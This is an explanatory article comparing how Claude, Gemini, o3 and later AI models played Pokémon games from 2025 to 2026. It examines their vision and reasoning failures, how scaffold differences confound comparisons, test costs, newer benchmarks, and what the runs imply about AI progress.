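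Claude still got badly stuck. The Team Rocket Hideout is a maze with arrow tiles that send the character sliding. The way forward began with two arrows on the left, but Claude knew that its goal was to the right. It came to that spot dozens of times, seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of them, and lost about 9,000 steps as a result. It was looking for an elevator, and at one point declared that a plain grey wall was the elevator. It also spent about 8,000 steps circling the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. It knew that it had to cut something to get in, but it tried to cut through the roof instead of the nearby tree. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

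The post's author, the same friend of Bradshaw's, compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on a basketball game fail to see a man in a gorilla suit walk through it. The author suspects that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each input matters, filters out whatever seems irrelevant. This is a guess, because nobody examined the inside of the model. But the errors increased when Claude thought it was close to its goal. Poor resolution would cause mistakes everywhere, so the pattern suggests that expectation is a cause.

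Opus 4.5's better notes also made it dependent on them. It could repeat almost any task once it had written down how, but one false assumption in a note could ruin days of play. The author likened it to a person who can't form new memories and lives by written reminders. A false belief could also persist without a visual error to support it. In Silph Co., an office tower, Opus 4.5 was sure that items on the ground were worthless, but one of them was a key card it needed. It spent just over 50,000 steps there, often missing the card and sometimes seeing it but dismissing it as an irrelevant person.

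Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, a late cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. According to the main text of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, it couldn't see the switches. The first commenter disagreed, writing that Opus 4.6 did see a tile that looked different from the rest, but often took it for an item or dismissed it as "floor decoration". It seldom thought to identify the target before pushing the boulder. At one point it had a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until Claude deleted it while tidying its memory. The commenter is probably more reliable here, because the post's author admits to not following that run closely. If the commenter is right, reasoning and memory were the main obstacles in Victory Road.

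The evidence suggests that in April 2025, bad vision caused many of the models' initial mistakes and bad reasoning kept the models from correcting them. Better vision prevented many of those mistakes, but it did much less to help models recover from the rest, which required them to detect that they were failing.

### What had eased by Opus 4.7

Both problems were smaller in Claude Opus 4.7, the version that finished the game in May 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes its vision as substantially better, with higher-resolution images. In the game, it saw the Victory Road switches and, after zooming in, could tell which way the arrow tiles pointed. It saw cuttable trees, though it didn't always realise it could cut them. It imagined objects near its goal much less often. It had also worked out how trainers (characters who start a battle when the player crosses their line of sight)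 behave, and could avoid them. Opus 4.5 had treated those battles as practically random.

It was also quicker than Opus 4.5 to drop an approach that wasn't working, although the author thought it a little more stubborn than 4.6. But it could also give up too soon. One commenter saw it leave a dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights up caves, which it didn't need because the scaffold already marked the walkable tiles. The scaffold had also changed to let Claude zoom in on parts of the screen and store screenshots for reference, so the improvement wasn't due to the model alone.

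Opus 4.7 still showed some of the old failures. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, could not find where to use its key card, and solved the problem only after leaving and coming back. In Victory Road it took nearly a day to find that it had to keep pushing one boulder to the left, although its notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch there.

A month later, in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Poor vision was therefore no longer a reason to need an overlay. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, independently tested Fable 5 on the opening of a Chinese translation of the game. It earned the first badge in 1,785 turns, but it had written "Oak's Parcel" in its plans 141 turns before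 it received the parcel, despite an instruction not to rely on remembered knowledge. On the same scaffold, it failed to cross an early route in Pokémon Crystal, a game set mainly in another region, in three attempts over 763 turns.

Hu concludes that Fable 5's fluency depends on how well it remembers a game rather than on how well it sees, but this is based on only one session per game. The Crystal failure may also show a weakness in vision that memory hides in FireRed, since a player with good sight should be able to find the gap in a row of ledges without remembering it. Memory alone was not enough in April 2025, when Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 mistook the aide for Oak even though they knew the opening of Pokémon Red.

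## Comparing the three models, then and since

Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the same scaffold did not produce a ranking, and later full playthroughs mostly went back to a different scaffold for each model.

### The same facts in different messages

All three models received the same information about the game, but the author packaged it differently for each. To press a button, a model sends the scaffold a structured request, and the scaffold replies with a message called a tool result. For Claude, the author kept the format of Hershey's code, in which the tool result contains about seven pieces of text and a screenshot, because he assumed that Anthropic knew how to prompt its own model. For Gemini, the scaffold joins the text into one long string and puts it before the screenshot, as Google's examples do. Gemini seemed to need this to notice the image consistently. o3 often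 failed to read information that appeared only in a tool result, so the author moved the text and screenshot into a follow-up message of the kind a user normally sends.

If all three models had received Claude's format, o3 would have played many steps without reading the game state, and Gemini would have played many without noticing the picture. Claude might then have come out ahead because of the format rather than its skill at Pokémon.

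Adapting the format removes that bias but leaves others. The author wrote the first instructions while watching Claude, so they may address Claude's mistakes best. The setup may also have favored o3, which probably got more hints per step than the others because it needed context summaries more often and each one triggered the critic. The notes give no way to estimate the size of either effect.

### The verdict in April 2025

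Bradshaw thought that Claude had certain advantages but would not rank it above Gemini because of Claude's "cripplingly bad vision". Yet Bradshaw was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better on the same scaffold. If it was, that might be a fluke of Gemini being able to see a kind of tree that Claude could not.

o3 had produced some of the most impressive play the author had ever seen. Besides once walking straight to the bedroom stairs, it correctly remembered the opening of the game and got its starter about as fast as possible. But it would not give up its own false claims, and the author was not confident that it would avoid getting stuck in an elaborate loop forever. The author suspected that this was the only thing keeping o3 from being clearly the best of the three.

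Claude and Gemini are close to a tie, and o3's place depends on whether its best play matters more than its chance of finishing. A strong opening is weak evidence that a model will finish, because even a small risk of getting permanently stuck adds up over a long game. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the game has 50 places where a model can get stuck, and each has a 2% chance of trapping o3 permanently. The chance that o3 gets past all of them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A model that plays less well but has only a 0.2% chance of getting permanently stuck at each place would finish about 90% of the time.

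### Did Gemini get further because it could see a tree?

Certain small trees in Pokémon Red block the way until the player removes them with a move called Cut. The author believed that bad vision had almost certainly ended Claude's progress on its livestream, because Claude could not tell one of these trees from the ordinary ones around it. A footnote adds that Claude had managed to cut trees on that run, but found it much harder with many other trees nearby. The author had not tested whether Gemini could pick out the tree, but guessed that this ability might be the only reason Gemini's stream had gone further.

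A commenter replied that Gemini did not need to see the tree, because its scaffold read cuttable trees, ledges and water from the game's memory and labelled them for the model. Other descriptions of the scaffold support the general point. Karten and colleagues list object positions, tile properties and navigability among the information that Gemini received, whereas Claude got its location, the walkable tiles and its team's statistics. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a test of models on Game Boy games, describes the Gemini scaffold as reading tile information from memory.

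The commenter also said that Gemini had memorised the whole walkthrough, while Claude didn't know what to do after the third badge. Bradshaw later came to a similar view, writing in May 2026 that Gemini's first run got much further simply because it had memorised that the exit from Cerulean City was a cuttable tree on the east side.

The original guess therefore doesn't explain the livestreams. A memorised route would lead Gemini to the tree, and a label would let it recognise the tree. Nobody ran Gemini with one of these aids removed, so their separate contributions are unknown. The guess could still be right about the author's scaffold, because the commenter agreed that Gemini sometimes identified the right tree in a plain screenshot and said that Claude never did. But the author's runs ended long before the first such tree mattered.

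### What a rigorous test would have cost

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* gives another example of the luck that led Bradshaw to estimate that at least ten full playthroughs would be needed. Gemini had just failed the Safari Zone because its inventory happened to be full, so it could not accept an item it needed. Bradshaw also expected new models to be out by the time that many runs were finished.

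Nobody published a price for such a test, but a rough one is easy to work out. Take ten runs for each of the three models. Assume that each run needs 36,801 steps, the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's second complete game, and that 1,000 steps cost $15, the lower of the author's rates:

3 models × 10 runs × 36,801 steps × $15 per 1,000 steps ≈ $16,600

This estimate is probably too low, since Gemini had a much more helpful scaffold in that game and o3 may have cost more per step. At 406.5 hours each, the 30 runs would take about 17 months in sequence but only 17 days in parallel, so money was a bigger obstacle than time, at least for a private person.

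Even ten runs per model would reveal only large differences. If a model's finishing times typically vary by 40% around their average, the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 13%, and the difference between two such averages by about 18%. One model would have to be roughly a third faster than another for the result to be convincing.

### The full games that followed

Several models have since finished a Pokémon game. The table also includes Claude Opus 4, which did not.

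| Model | Game | Scaffold | Outcome | Hours | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Extensive, changed during the run | Finished 2 May 2025 | 813 | about 106,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Extensive, fixed | Finished June 2025 | 406.5 | 36,801 |
| o3 | Red | Extensive | Finished mid-2025 | about 388 | 18,184 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Red | Light | Still at three badges when o3 finished | about 380 | about 54,000 |
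| GPT-5 | Red | Custom | Finished August 2025 | – | 6,470 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly minimal | Finished late 2025 | 108 | 9,454 |
| A later Gemini run | Blue | Reduced | Finished about March 2026 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Light | Finished May 2026 | 325 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Win announced June 2026 | just over 50 | – |

The hours for the two early Gemini runs come from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model. The step counts for o3 and GPT-5 are from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Most of the other figures are from posts and comments by Bradshaw and his friend.

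The figures in the step column can't be compared directly. Karten and colleagues point out that the projects have no shared definition of a "step", an "action" or a "turn". Opus 4.7, for instance, could queue more button presses in one step than earlier Claude models could, and one viewer suspected that it had needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Google reported hours instead, to allow for models that take longer over each action. But the livestreams freeze the game while the model thinks, so faster company servers also reduce a model's hours.

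Gemini's two early runs are the easiest to compare, because they share a developer and a game. The second took half the hours and about a third of the steps. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's own description, the scaffold by then had a helper for boulder puzzles as well as the text map and the path planner, and its critic reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns. The second run had all these parts from the start, but it also used a newer version of Gemini, so the improvement can't all be credited to the scaffold. Gemini still played carelessly. It needed seven tries to beat the final series of opponents, and after defeats it spent many hours solving Victory Road again even though it could have flown past it.

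Joel Z restarted Gemini's second run on 22 May 2025 so that it would begin together with Claude Opus 4's run. About 400 hours later, Gemini had finished the game and Opus 4 was stuck at three badges. However, Opus 4 had a much lighter scaffold, and Bradshaw thought it very likely that it could also beat the game with an advanced one.

The later Gemini run addresses part of this objection. It had no minimap, no ready-made helpers for finding paths or moving boulders, and no precomputed data on walkable tiles. The notes' author considered this scaffold comparable to Claude's, and Gemini won with it about two months before Opus 4.7 did. But Gemini could write its own Python pathfinding programs, which may be a considerable advantage in a game full of mazes. The result suggests Gemini did not need its most elaborate help, but it can't show which of the 2025 models was better.

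Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots alone, in about an hour less than GPT-5.5 had needed with an elaborate scaffold. For an average person, Bradshaw used a figure of about 30 hours. *GameBoyWorlds* attributes the companies' full-game wins to scaffolds that read the game's memory, and concludes that even leading models can't play through a game like Pokémon without such help. Fable 5's win weakens that conclusion, though it may hold for less familiar games, such as the fan-made Pokémon Brown, for which a model has memorised fewer walkthroughs.

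### What o3's win means for the looping worry

o3's completed game disproves the strongest version of the author's worry. If its stubbornness had been bound to trap it somewhere whatever the scaffold, it could not have finished Pokémon Red. It did so in about 388 hours.

Bradshaw's worry was narrower, because it came from watching o3 on one scaffold. The winning run had an advanced custom scaffold, which he compared to Gemini's. Karten and colleagues list a goal tracker, a notepad, tile colours and a minimap that the model built for itself. A record of explored ground could show o3 that it had already searched the same corner for hours, and a goal tracker could direct it elsewhere. Either might end a loop without making o3 any better at doubting itself. The context wipes Bradshaw suggested would be a cruder remedy of the same kind.

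One win is also weak evidence of how often o3 would fail. In the made-up example above, o3 would finish about one game in three, so a single success would be no surprise. A better test would be to run o3 many times on the notes' scaffold and count the permanent loops. A commenter on Bradshaw's announcement of the win wished for a similar test, with o3 and Gemini playing on a scaffold as weak as Claude's.

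### How later tests made comparison fairer

The PokéAgent Challenge, a research competition that Karten and colleagues organised in 2025 and described in 2026, tried to separate the model from the scaffold. The organisers classify every system by five features: what it is told about the game, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its actions, and whether anyone trained the model further for the task. Every system plays the same game (Pokémon Emerald) over the same route (15 milestones, ending with the first gym leader), and the organisers count an action each time the model sends button presses. The game keeps running while the model reasons, so slow reasoning uses up time.

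Five models then played on the same scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, but it used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both time and cost. Claude completed every milestone but cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

The ranking still depends on the measure. Among the teams that entered with their own systems, the one that used the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time. The winner used 1,608 steps but took 40 minutes, because it had turned a language model's plans into small, fast neural networks. A shared scaffold may also suit one company's models better than another's, as Claude's message format would have in 2025.

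Even describing the scaffolds is difficult. Karten and colleagues write that the livestream systems had no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions, but by April 2025 both the Claude and Gemini streams had a critic for this purpose. Joel Z avoided some of these problems in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, which compares two generations of one company's model by racing them in the same scaffold.

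The newest comparison uses a general programming scaffold instead of one designed for Pokémon. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had models play Pokémon Blue up to the first badge and counted frames, the images the game draws about 60 times a second. Counting frames measures time inside the game and avoids disputes over what counts as a step.

| Player | Frames to first badge | Approximate game time |
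|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | not reached | – |

Only months earlier, Karten and colleagues had found that programming scaffolds did badly on Emerald, so three successes with such a scaffold are a clear advance, although Blue is a different game. Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of 1.8, is less certain, because a single model's slowest run in the PokéAgent tests took more than three times as long as its fastest.

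Fujinuma and colleagues also gave models a recording of Opus 5's successful run and 200 rounds to edit it into a faster one. The models barely improved it, and the results stayed at nearly four times the record. Reaching the badge and finding a better route to it seem to be quite different abilities.

### What Bradshaw inferred about AI progress

In the discussion under the notes in April 2025, Bradshaw proposed testing real progress by whether models could get through Pokémon Red quickly and cheaply on a basic scaffold, without needing weeks and tens of thousands of steps. He approved of VideoGameBench for this reason. He added that as long as models kept "stumbling around like this", he would remain sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive within a few years. In a footnote to his post two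 days earlier, "Man these goalposts are heavy", he had joked about how critics of AI are often accused of raising their standards after each success.

Fable 5 has since passed much of that test, though on FireRed rather than Red. Its scaffold was more basic than Bradshaw had asked for, and the run took about two days of play instead of weeks. Anthropic published neither the number of steps nor the cost, so whether the run was cheap is still open to argument. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports paying $73.50 for 2,000 turns, which took six and three-quarter hours. At that rate, 50 hours of play would take about 15,000 turns and cost about $540, but Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

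Pokémon was never a very direct measure of how close AGI was. A model that struggled to interpret pixel art could be much better at other work than its play suggested. Karten and colleagues found a related mismatch in Pokémon battles, where two underlying factors that accounted for 91% of the variation in models' scores on 49 standard tests accounted for only 27% of the variation in their battle results. Battles are a separate task from exploring the game world, so this is only indirect evidence about navigation, but it is still a reason to be cautious about predicting general progress from Pokémon, in either direction.

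Bradshaw's tone had changed by 2026. In a comment about coming political fights over superintelligence, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was "seemingly at hand". He did not cite Pokémon as the reason, and he had other evidence. In another post he described how much he had come to rely on AI in his own work reviewing code. His 2025 remark had treated stumbling as a reason for doubt, but he had not said that a model that stopped stumbling would persuade him.
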